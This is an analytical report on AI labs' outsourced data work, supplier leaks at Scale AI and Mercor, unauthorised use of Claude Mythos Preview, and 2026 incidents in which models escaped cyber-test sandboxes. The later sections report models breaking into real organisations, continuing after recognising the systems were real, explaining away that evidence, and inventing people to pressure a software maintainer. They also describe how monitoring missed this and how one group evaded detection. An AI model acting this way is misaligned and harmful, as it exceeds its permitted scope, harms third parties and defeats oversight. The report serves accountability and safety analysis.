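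Sama delivered its last labels in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end. OpenAI valued the work over the whole partnership at about $150,000. When Sama's human resources staff told the labellers that the company no longer wanted to expose them to such material, some replied that the job was how they provided for their families. Most moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop content moderation and all its work on language data. It let a $3.9 million contract with Facebook lapse, eliminating about 200 jobs in Nairobi.

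### xAI's tutors

New tutors on xAI's human data team had to study a training document that set out the company's "principles" and how to spot bias, five workers told Business Insider for *Inside Grok's war on woke*. In the spring of 2025, xAI sent the team a waiver and asked them to accept that they would encounter violent, sexual and otherwise disturbing content, which might traumatise them or cause psychological stress. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin obtained a copy for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation published in early 2026, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. Soon after the waiver went out, human resources told the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material.

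Over the following months the team heard sexual conversations between users and Grok, including some that people had held with the chatbot in Tesla cars. A manager said this material came up while the team was training Grok to have such conversations. An employee working on speech recognition said the team regularly used explicit conversations, and sometimes depictions of sexual violence, for training. Another employee, who worked on Grok's image generator, often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. Musk and xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions.

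Some projects consisted mainly of sexual content. Staff on "Project Rabbit", which was meant to improve Grok's voice, had to transcribe explicit conversations and allegedly read semi-pornographic scripts aloud, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’*. The article summarises an investigation by Business Insider, whose reporters interviewed 30 current and former workers. Twelve of them said they had come across sexually explicit material, in some cases including child sexual abuse material. These interviews are weak evidence of how common such exposure was across the whole workforce.

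Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* connects this exposure to Grok itself, which had a flirtatious avatar that could strip on command, a "sexy" mode and a "spicy" setting for images and video. Riana Pfefferkorn, who researches technology policy at Stanford, told the reporters that a company that doesn't draw a hard line at unpleasant content will face more grey areas. Tutors have to look at a borderline image long enough to decide whether it is legal.

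The tutors also had access to what xAI's users had said in private, whereas Sama's labellers read passages that appeared to come from the internet. Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* reports that some workers felt they were eavesdropping and said users clearly didn't realise people would be listening. Employing tutors directly doesn't remove the risk that one of them could leak a recording and expose an identifiable person.

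### Faces and voices

xAI also asked some tutors to become training data themselves. At a staff meeting in April 2025 a company lawyer, Lily Lim, said that xAI was developing avatars for Grok's users to talk to and would need biometric data from employees to teach them to look and act human. MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion* quotes this from a report in the Wall Street Journal and adds that employees felt "compelled" to take part. One of the avatars was Ani, a sexualised anime companion.

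Lim asked for recordings of faces and voices. The company wanted the tutors to sign a perpetual, worldwide licence to use and distribute their likenesses, and a later notice described the recordings as a job requirement, according to Particle.news' *xAI Forced Staff to Surrender Biometric Data to Train ‘Ani’*, a short summary of the same reporting. xAI denies that it forced staff to hand over the data. But a tutor who believes such a notice will probably make the recordings, whether or not xAI would have dismissed anyone for refusing.

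Meta has since turned to its employees for training data on a larger scale. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the company was installing software on its US staff's work computers to track their screens and keystrokes. Direct employment makes this collection easier because the lab owns the computers and sets the conditions of the job. To get the same recordings from a supplier's staff, a lab would have to negotiate with the supplier. In the United States, collecting them might also strengthen the case that the lab was a joint employer of those staff.

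### What a direct job changed

Pay and benefits are the clearest gain from direct employment. xAI advertises a related job, *Senior Analyst* in child safety, at $43.75 to $62.50 an hour, with equity, medical cover, disability insurance and a retirement plan. It warns applicants that they may see pornography, threats and other graphic material. A senior analyst presumably earns more than a tutor, so these figures show the kind of package that comes with a direct job, not what tutors received. Much of the gap with Sama also comes from the country rather than the contract. Google's generalist raters in the United States, who work for a supplier, started at $16 an hour, about eight times the top rate at Sama in the workers' account.

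Direct employment also shortened the route for reports, because they went to the company that could change the model. xAI told staff to flag child sexual abuse material and other illegal content in an internal system, which quarantined it so that it could not influence later training. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire* (2025) describes how, by September 2025, staff also had to report it to their managers. The only comparable contact at Sama for which there is evidence is a labeller's written question to OpenAI's researchers, asking whether a story counted as sexual violence if the victim's consent became ambiguous halfway through. The answer would have determined how the filter treated many similar stories. The document records no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment.

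It is harder to tell what happened to the reports at xAI. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that collects reports of child abuse material, said that xAI had filed no reports for 2024, while OpenAI and Anthropic had reported AI-generated cases. Most of the events the tutors described happened after that year, so this isn't evidence that xAI ignored their flags. But the company seems to have had little experience of passing on such reports when the volume of explicit material grew.

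### Refusing and objecting

At first xAI advised people on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 xAI had changed the rule, and the person working on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. Google had similarly withdrawn its raters' option to skip prompts outside their expertise. If a company lets workers skip items to benefit the model rather than to protect them, it can withdraw that option as soon as its goals for the model change.

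A waiver doesn't replace it. Telling people in advance what they will see is useful, particularly for candidates who can still turn the job down. For existing staff, signing mostly records that they knew the risk. Many of those who signed worked on general projects as well as adult ones. Explicit requests could turn up in any project, so choosing a milder one gave only partial protection. Staff could always quit. One former worker told Business Insider that they had left because of the amount of upsetting material. Others resigned after xAI assigned them to Ani instead of technical projects, according to the South Korean newspaper Herald Business.

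Staff at Sama and X objected to policies rather than refusing individual tasks, and Sama's staff got a quicker result. When Sama's East Africa team objected to the image order, the company's executives ended the pilot at once and the whole relationship with OpenAI within weeks. At X, the social network whose safety teams dealt with what Grok's users posted, staff repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X nevertheless gained xAI's image-editing tools in December 2025. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December, about 23,000 of which appeared to depict children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors generated by Grok.

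One likely reason for the difference is that Sama could refuse a client and lose only that client's money, whereas X's safety staff were asking their own management to give up something it wanted. A separate employer can refuse work on its workers' behalf, but Sama also had its own reputation to protect. The labellers, some of whom wanted to keep the job, had no more say in ending the contracts than they'd had in the pace of the work.

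Working for a related company did not help X's safety teams much either. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that the teams found it difficult to work out which xAI team to contact. xAI's own AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, so few people could receive a warning even when it reached the right place.

### Layoffs and later changes

In September 2025 xAI laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team. Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025), citing Business Insider, reports that the company told staff by email on a Friday night that it was cutting back its generalist tutors. Tangermann adds that the cuts included senior people and that a college student who had finished high school in 2023 took charge of the department. Direct employment therefore gave the tutors little more security than Google's raters had. Sama's workers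 did better in one respect, since most of them moved to other projects.

A direct employer can close a worker's account without waiting for notice from a supplier. But workers who leave abruptly lose access to the internal systems where they had been reporting problems, and when 500 leave at once, the employer loses a good deal of knowledge about what goes wrong with a model.

After the January 2026 scandal over images of real women that Grok had "undressed", X announced that it would block such images where they are illegal, and xAI advertised new safety jobs. Herald Business reported later in 2026 that the safety team had shrunk from about six people at the end of 2025, so the recruitment may not have made up for departures. By then xAI belonged to SpaceX, another of Musk's companies.

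### Why the two cases don't isolate the effect of employment

The cases differ in too many other ways to attribute the results to the contract. Sama used about three dozen people in Kenya in 2021 and 2022, while xAI had hundreds of tutors in 2025. Sama's labellers read text to help build a filter against abuse. Some of xAI's tutors helped make a chatbot better at sexual conversation, and a worker who can tolerate the first job may reasonably object to the second. Musk was also pushing to increase the time users spent with Grok, and an outside supplier under the same pressure might have had to handle the same recordings.

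The evidence also differs, with payslips and contracts supporting much of what is known about Sama. A copy of xAI's waiver is available, but what is known about daily work there comes mainly from interviews with people who chose to speak. None of this evidence compares the mental health of the two groups. A fairer test would look at one lab that gave the same material to its own staff and to a supplier's staff in the same city, and compare how often each group skipped items, asked for counselling and reported faults.

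### What labs disclose about data workers

OpenAI did not name its labelling suppliers at the time of the Sama contracts, and it has disclosed little about them since. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the o3 and o4-mini models, gives the company zero on all three questions about human-made data. The questions cover the main sources of the data, the instructions they receive, and the workers' pay, locations and protections. In describing its training data, OpenAI mentions only information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate".

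The last of those questions is easy to score on. Stanford CRFM would award the point even to a developer that admitted it didn't know its data workers' conditions, and its sample answer, about an invented company with a team in the United States and a supplier in Kenya, is two sentences long. OpenAI disclosed neither the conditions nor a lack of knowledge about them. Anthropic's 2026 risk report went further in one respect by giving the approximate number of data workers on its feedback platforms, but that number doesn't show whether those workers can refuse a task.

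A lab has a legitimate reason not to name its suppliers, because thieves would know where to look. That reason doesn't apply to publishing what labellers are paid, which countries they work in or whether they can skip harmful material. Publishing these details would also give the lab a reason to check them. In 2022 OpenAI believed that Sama's workers had one-to-one counselling and could opt out freely. When a journalist asked about this, OpenAI learned that some workers disagreed. If it had needed to make those claims publicly, calling a few labellers in Nairobi would have been an easy way to check them first.

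## Leaks through suppliers: Scale AI, Mercor and Claude Mythos Preview

A labelling supplier's files show what its clients are trying to build, so a thief might want them. Suppose a lab orders 5,000 prompts about contract law, asks for graders who have practised as lawyers, and tells them to take off two points for any invented citation. Even without the model's weights or an account at the lab, anyone who reads the order learns that the lab is training its model for legal work, that the current version probably makes up cases, and how the lab intends to fix this.

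Such orders are hard to keep secret because every grader has to read the rules. Least privilege can stop a worker on one project from opening the instructions for another, but graders still need the instructions for their own. Some suppliers also work for several labs at once, presumably because few firms can find and manage thousands of specialists at short notice. One supplier may therefore know what three or four rival labs are working on.

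### Scale AI's open documents

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, was managing projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The files included internal instructions and training data, and at least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google's work.

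Scale didn't use document permissions to limit who could read its files. The owner of an online document can open it to named people, who must log in, or to anyone who has its web address. With named readers, the owner can remove someone who leaves the project. A link still works for a contractor who has left and for a stranger who finds it in a forwarded message, and the owner usually can't tell who has used it. Scale's contractors called the system "incredibly janky", but sharing by link saves a supplier the time it would take to add and remove hundreds of freelancers one by one.

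Outsiders could also edit some of the documents, which is arguably worse than reading them. Raters use grading rules to decide which answers to reward, so someone who changed a line in those rules could have altered the training data, and through it the model, without accessing the lab's own systems. It is not known whether anyone did this.

Scale was responsible for these settings, though its clients could easily have checked them. A Google employee with a link to one of the manuals could have tried opening it in a browser without logging in. The fix is also easy, because a company can block public links across all its documents at once, but this doesn't remove copies people have already made.

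Scale was losing business at the time, but not necessarily because of the documents. Fortune (2025) had reported on 19 June that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale, days after Meta bought a 49% stake for $14.3 billion and hired Scale's founder. OpenAI said it had started winding down the work before the Meta deal because it wanted more specialised data, and that Scale met only a small fraction of its needs.

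Meta bought nearly half of Scale, which had been handling confidential instructions for two of Meta's competitors, Google and xAI. That doesn't mean Meta saw any of their files. But document permissions can't protect a lab from a change in its supplier's ownership. A lab can vet a supplier thoroughly and still find a year later that a rival has bought into it, after the supplier has learned a good deal about the lab's plans.

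### How hackers reached Mercor

Mercor sells the kind of specialised data that OpenAI said it was looking for. Three school friends founded the San Francisco company in 2023. It recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers, bankers and journalists to produce training material. Its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). In October 2025 investors valued Mercor at $10 billion.

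The hackers got in through software that Mercor used but had not written, a method known as a supply-chain attack. On 19 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a tool that scans code for security flaws. This gave the group the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free library for connecting applications to AI services. TeamPCP then published two tampered versions of LiteLLM. They collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials from the machines they ran on and sent these to the attackers. Someone with a company's cloud credentials can often download whatever the company's own programs can access.

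The tampered versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but that was long enough to reach many companies, because programmers and automated systems download LiteLLM 97 million times a month, or about 90,000 times in an average 40 minutes. Many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions. The Next Web and one of the lawsuits against Mercor date the attack to 27 March, but TechInformed reports that the security company Datadog puts it on 24 March.

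Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. It was the first to confirm publicly that this campaign had breached it, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks such attacks. Mercor had finished its investigation by 25 June, when it sent contractors a *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that again gave LiteLLM as the cause. The notice calls LiteLLM a code scanning tool, which better describes Trivy.

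### What the hackers took

Lapsus$, an older hacking group that some researchers believe was working with TeamPCP, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. Fortune (2026) reported that the group had published samples on its leak site. The Next Web presents the four-terabyte figure as Mercor's finding, but SANS attributes it to the hackers. Mercor at first would not say whether anyone had taken data. Contractors who sued provided more detail. Writing in the Wall Street Journal, Bindley (2026) counted at least seven class actions by 22 April. The evidence is much better for some of the material than for the rest.

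| Material | Evidence that hackers obtained it |
|---|---|
| Contractors' personal information | Mercor confirmed it in June |
| Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI | Samples from Lapsus$, apparently genuine |
| 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents | Claims by the hackers and in court filings |
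| Facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers | Allegations in the lawsuits |
| Names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people | The Next Web reports it as a possibility |
| Labs' rules for choosing and labelling data, and their training strategies | The Next Web, drawing on WIRED, reports it as a possibility |

The labs were most worried about the last row, which has the weakest evidence, but the rows overlap. The plaintiffs say that Mercor monitored its contractors' computers and shared the results with clients. A screenshot of someone grading answers for Meta could show the prompt, the answer and perhaps the rule they were applying, so a collection of these screenshots would reveal a lab's methods as well as a worker's habits. Mercor strongly disputes the claims in the lawsuits and calls them speculative.

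The plaintiffs also allege that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. A firm that hires bankers and lawyers for what they learned in earlier jobs has to make sure they don't bring their old employers' documents.

### Meta's pause and the contractors

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. A spokesman confirmed this to Bindley and said Meta was investigating. OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects running. Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web understood that Google was assessing how far the breach reached.

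A pause keeps new material out of a supplier's systems while the client investigates, but it doesn't recover anything hackers already have. OpenAI may have carried on because it concluded that its existing projects were already compromised, or that they weren't affected.

Contractors on Meta projects reportedly could not log paid hours during the pause, according to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*. On one project to improve how models check information across several sources, staff heard only that Mercor was reassessing the project's scope. Mercor emailed its contractors about a security incident in early April, but the notice with its findings and an offer of free credit monitoring came almost three months after the attack. Anyone whose identity documents had been stolen would want to act sooner.

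### Who was responsible for Mercor's security

LiteLLM's maintainers were responsible for protecting the account that published their software, and Mercor was responsible for which updates its systems accepted and how much a thief could reach with stolen keys. A company can wait a few days before installing a new version of a library, which would have avoided this attack but delays security fixes. It can also give each program keys to only the data that program needs.

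Controls on outgoing traffic might also have helped. At a cap of ten megabits a second, four terabytes would take 37 days to copy, but a limit that low may be impractical for a company that handles interview videos all day. Mercor could more easily have deleted videos and identity documents once it had finished with them.

The labs were responsible for what they sent to Mercor and for checking how it stored their material. Anthropic requires cloud partners to match its own controls, but its published description of those requirements covers the machines that hold model weights. A labelling supplier never needs the weights, so a lab could easily treat it as a minor security risk even though the supplier's files describe the lab's next model.

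### Does sharing a supplier make a leak more likely?

The Next Web points out that when competitors rely on the same supplier, a single breach can expose all of them. Sharing a supplier doesn't necessarily raise the risk for any one lab. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five labs and that hackers have a 5% chance of breaching any given supplier in a year. If each lab has its own supplier and breaches are independent, the chance that at least one lab loses data is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The chance that all five do is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million.

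| | Five separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| A particular lab loses data | 5% | 5% |
| At least one lab loses data | 23% | 5% |
| All five labs lose data | About 1 in 3 million | 5% |

Sharing a supplier makes leaks rarer across the industry but much larger, and leaves each lab's risk unchanged. However, the 5% is unlikely to stay fixed. A supplier that holds five labs' plans will attract more capable thieves. It can also afford a larger security team than five small firms could, although Mercor's annualized revenue of $500 million by September 2025 didn't prevent its leak.

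Leaks at different suppliers may also not be independent. Five suppliers might all run LiteLLM, and a tampered version could then compromise them all at once. A lab that wants to avoid this would have to ask its suppliers what software they depend on as well as which other labs they serve.

A lab could instead divide its work among five suppliers, so that none sees the whole plan. Its chance of losing something in a year then rises from 5% to 23%, but each breach exposes only about a fifth of the material. This makes sense if the secret lies in how the pieces fit together, but less so for contractors' identity documents, since each of the five firms would need to keep a set.

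### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The public first learned of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) found draft announcements of the model in a data store that Anthropic itself had left unsecured. No report blamed a supplier. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to selected organisations, because in testing the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers and had written working attacks on them. The programme, Project Glasswing, started with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. About 40 more organisations got access so that they could fix their own software first.

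Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. The forum's members look for information about unreleased AI models. One of them had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for another company. The group combined this access with details of how Anthropic sets up its models, some of which came from the Mercor breach, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*.

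If that is right, some of Anthropic's information did leave Mercor, which until then had been only a possibility. It also shows how a fairly dull secret can become useful. Knowing how a lab arranges its models doesn't give anyone permission to use them, but the group apparently could not have found Mythos with the contractor's permission alone.

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access. How it used the model is less certain. Bloomberg's source said that the group wanted to play with new models rather than cause damage, and that it built simple websites and avoided cybersecurity prompts, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic has not confirmed this, but if it is true, the weakness was not specific to the Mythos launch.

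Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the supplier's environment or affected its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). This is reassuring about the weights and Anthropic's internal network, but less so about Mythos, since people could use the model from within the supplier's environment. Anthropic also made the statement within about a day of Bloomberg's report, too early for a full investigation.

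Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome. The supplier's name isn't public either; Bloomberg withheld it for security reasons. The trade publication VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it knew exactly how the group got in or whether it had cut off the access. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) still cited Bloomberg's report that the group could use the model.

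### Conflicting accounts of the contractor's part

Bloomberg described a person who was allowed to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work, and a group that built on that access. SiliconANGLE wrote that the group used that person's credentials, which sounds more like a shared login. Tom's Hardware wrote that the worker broke into a protected environment and then gave colleagues access to the model. The latter two rely on Bloomberg's reporting, so Bloomberg's wording probably deserves the most weight.

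The difference affects which control failed. If several people shared one login, Anthropic or the supplier needed to give each person an account that only they could use, for example by requiring a physical key to log in. Anthropic already requires its own staff to use such keys. If the contractor's own account opened Mythos, its permissions were too broad. Someone who is allowed to test one model shouldn't automatically be able to use another, even if they know where to find it.

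Reports also differ on whether the person still worked for the contractor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes someone currently employed there. The Bloomberg extract describes a worker at a contractor who has "performed contract work" for the company that provided the access, which could mean the work was over. If it was, the missing control was prompt removal of access, and the supplier may have failed to tell Anthropic that the job had ended. If the work was continuing, the account was legitimately open and only its scope was wrong.

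The supplier was responsible for its workers and the accounts it managed, but not for which models those accounts could open, which was Anthropic's responsibility. Only Anthropic could have put Mythos behind a separate list of approved users, so a careless supplier is at most half of the explanation. Suppliers that run safety tests often need access to unreleased models, which is a reason to grant that access one model at a time.

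### Could Anthropic have prevented it?

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "it was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Over a year, he is probably right. If 3,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of at least one leak is about 95% over the year but less than 1% on the first day. The reported route in was through a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic, so having fewer Glasswing partners wouldn't have closed it. Lindner also said that if a random forum had got in, China already had too, but he offered no evidence.

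Hart (2026) makes the stronger criticism in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, an analysis for The Verge. Mercor had confirmed its breach a week before the Mythos announcement, so Anthropic knew that outsiders might have information about its systems. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told Hart that the failure was "entirely imaginable" and of a kind the industry had dealt with for 20 years. Anthropic could also log who used the model, but a reporter discovered the group before the company did.

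In Anthropic's defence, Mercor hadn't yet said what the hackers had taken, and its investigation ran until June. But Anthropic could check its own records of what it had given Mercor and assume that all of it had been stolen. It could also have protected Mythos without knowing anything about the theft, by limiting access to a list of approved users, which keeps strangers out even if they know where the model is.

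Monitoring that looked only for dangerous requests would have had more trouble catching the group, which apparently chose tasks like building a simple website because they were ordinary. Checking who was using Mythos would have worked better, since only about 50 outside organisations were supposed to have it. An evaluation contractor's account that wasn't on the list should have stood out on 7 April, whatever its prompts.

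## Evaluation contractors and the test incidents of 2026

The people who used Mythos Preview without permission reportedly got access through a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic. Such firms also test whether a model could break into a company's network. Between July and September 2026, four labs disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during such tests.

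### Who does what in an outside test

Labs hire outside assessors for three main reasons, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's members. An assessor can check the lab's own results, test the model with methods the lab didn't choose, or supply expertise and staff the lab lacks. The Forum added that few organisations could do these assessments rigorously and securely, and that there were no technical standards for them.

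One of those few is the red-teaming firm Irregular. The Tel Aviv company, formerly Pattern Labs, raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*. By 2026 it was testing models for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which describe the same tests, show most clearly how the work was divided. Anthropic supplied the model with its cyber filters off but its safety training intact. Irregular built the simulated network and invented the company to attack. The model's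 instructions gave the fictional company's name and internal addresses, and included a statement from Anthropic that the environment was a simulation with no internet access.

Nobody reliably watched the runs as they happened. Before a release, Irregular carries out thousands of simulations or more, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Both companies could stop a test, but that is of little use if no one is watching it. Anthropic itself decided to halt all its cyber evaluations in July, and Irregular disabled the affected test.

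Labs let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, switch off their cyber filters. AISI builds its own test networks and runs and monitors the tests itself, so no contractor would be responsible if something went wrong.

### The incidents

The table lists the incidents by the lab whose models were involved. OpenAI and Meta gave no date for the break-ins in their statements. The May dates for those two labs come from *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

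| Models from | Tester | When it happened | Discovered | Made public | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Three organisations |
| OpenAI | Irregular | May | By 29 July | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | Irregular | May | Late July | 5 August | One company |
| Google | Irregular | May | Late July | 18 September | Three companies |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | Real people and a public software project; no resulting harm found |

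Anthropic's earliest incidents therefore went unnoticed for about three months, and the others at Irregular for about two. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, in which its models had broken out of an internal test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and on 27 July it told Irregular what it had found. Two days later Irregular notified OpenAI that its models had also been involved, according to OpenAI (2026). Constantin writes that Irregular told all four labs, but Irregular learned of Anthropic's case from Anthropic.

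Anthropic found the problem in six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of those it reviewed. The four most serious runs affected the same organisation. The model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, harmful code that the model had published ran on 15 real systems. In a third incident, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it compromised one company.

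Less is known about Meta's case. According to a source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the victim's internal systems. On American public radio, Huo called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" (*Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, 2026).

Google confirmed its three cases only after the Wall Street Journal reported on them, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google had known about them since late July. Google did not think the break-ins warranted public disclosure because they had not harmed the companies, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. It did inform the three companies and the authorities.

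The counts in the table add up to eight organisations, but the true number is probably lower because some of the labs are counting the same victim. Irregular had invented a company name that matched a real web domain, and it says that models from several of its customers attacked that domain.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. Ten of the runs included unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August.

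Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or 21%. This rate isn't comparable to the one in Anthropic's review, which was thousands of times lower. Anthropic counted every run in which its model could have obtained internet access, and most of those runs probably gave the model no reason to look outside the test. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and set a hard task, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means.

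### How each party explained it

| Party | Cause it gave | What it said about its own part |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A misunderstanding with Irregular, and a misconfiguration that left the internet open | Both sides could have caught it; Anthropic would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" |
| OpenAI | A misconfiguration in the testing environment | It would review its own approach to outside testing |
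| Meta | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" | It was investigating |
| Google | A fault in the testing environment | Its model stopped each time; it agreed changes to testing with Irregular |
| Irregular | Internet access left open unintentionally, and "human oversight" in choosing the company's name | It had fixed the problem and would agree each test's set-up with clients more clearly |
| AISI | Deliberate internet access without monitoring built for the test | It had not revisited an old judgement about risk quickly enough |

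Meta's wording, quoted from CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026), puts the mistake entirely on the contractor. Anthropic's refers to a misunderstanding, which, unlike a misconfiguration, requires two parties that believe different things about the same setting. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access. Irregular writes that controlled internet access is sometimes essential to a realistic test, and one of its lessons is to document each test's set-up with its clients. This suggests that Anthropic and Irregular had never written down whether these environments should be online, although neither has said so.

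Irregular insists that all the labs' disclosures concern a single issue from a single test scenario. This fits the clash of names. It fits Anthropic's account less well, because Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different fictional scenarios. The name explains why models attacked one particular company, but the open internet connection affected more than one test. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that blocking the connection was a matter of "basic control measures". Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also reports that Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new process.

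Constantin concludes that the episode was mainly about managing a supplier, since one faulty environment caused what had looked like four separate failures. That is right about how the models got access, but it leaves out what they did with it, which varied between models. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real but carried on, while a newer research model stopped once it realised this. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases.

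Anthropic's view also changed. On 30 July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. A month later it listed two alignment problems, which no contractor can fix, alongside the operational one. Its models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

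### The halt and the new conditions

Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts in its review. Internal tests resumed after a brief pause, and external tests had resumed by 31 August.

On that date Anthropic also admitted a gap in its security work. Since April it had been strengthening its defences across the company, including by cutting its own staff's access and moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, which belonged to someone else in outside tests.

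Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to four practices:

- **Isolation.** The test runs without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. Anthropic and the tester decide on exceptions case by case.
- **Checks beforehand.** The tester has the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision, and confirms that the task can be solved.
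- **Scope.** Every prompt says which targets and actions are allowed, and phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment.
- **Live monitoring.** An automated monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alerts a person if the model goes out of scope, and ends the run.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. The third practice corrects Anthropic's own mistake, since its prompt had contained a false statement. An instruction not to use the internet still applies even if someone has left a connection open.

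OpenAI has gone less far in public. On 4 August it promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. Those are the right subjects, but OpenAI does not appear to have published final conditions for outside tests.

### Do the conditions settle who is accountable?

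The commitments are part of the answer because they settle who has to do what. A tester that leaves internet access open now will break an explicit commitment, whereas in the spring each side could say it had misunderstood the other. Anthropic also keeps a say over internet access for its unreleased models, so it will share responsibility for any test it allows online.

But the tester is responsible for most of the work, and Anthropic has not said publicly who checks that it gets done, what happens if it doesn't, or who informs and compensates a victim. Private contracts may cover these points. Anthropic has promised more rigorous checks on its vendors, which would help if they include testing a contractor's environment rather than relying on the contractor's assurances.

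Monitoring in particular should not be left to the contractor alone. Anthropic found all three incidents by reading transcripts it already had, so it could have found the first in April. It now plans to expand its own continuous monitoring of evaluations, which means that both it and the contractor would monitor a test. It should be clear which of them is expected to act first, because each may otherwise assume the other is watching.

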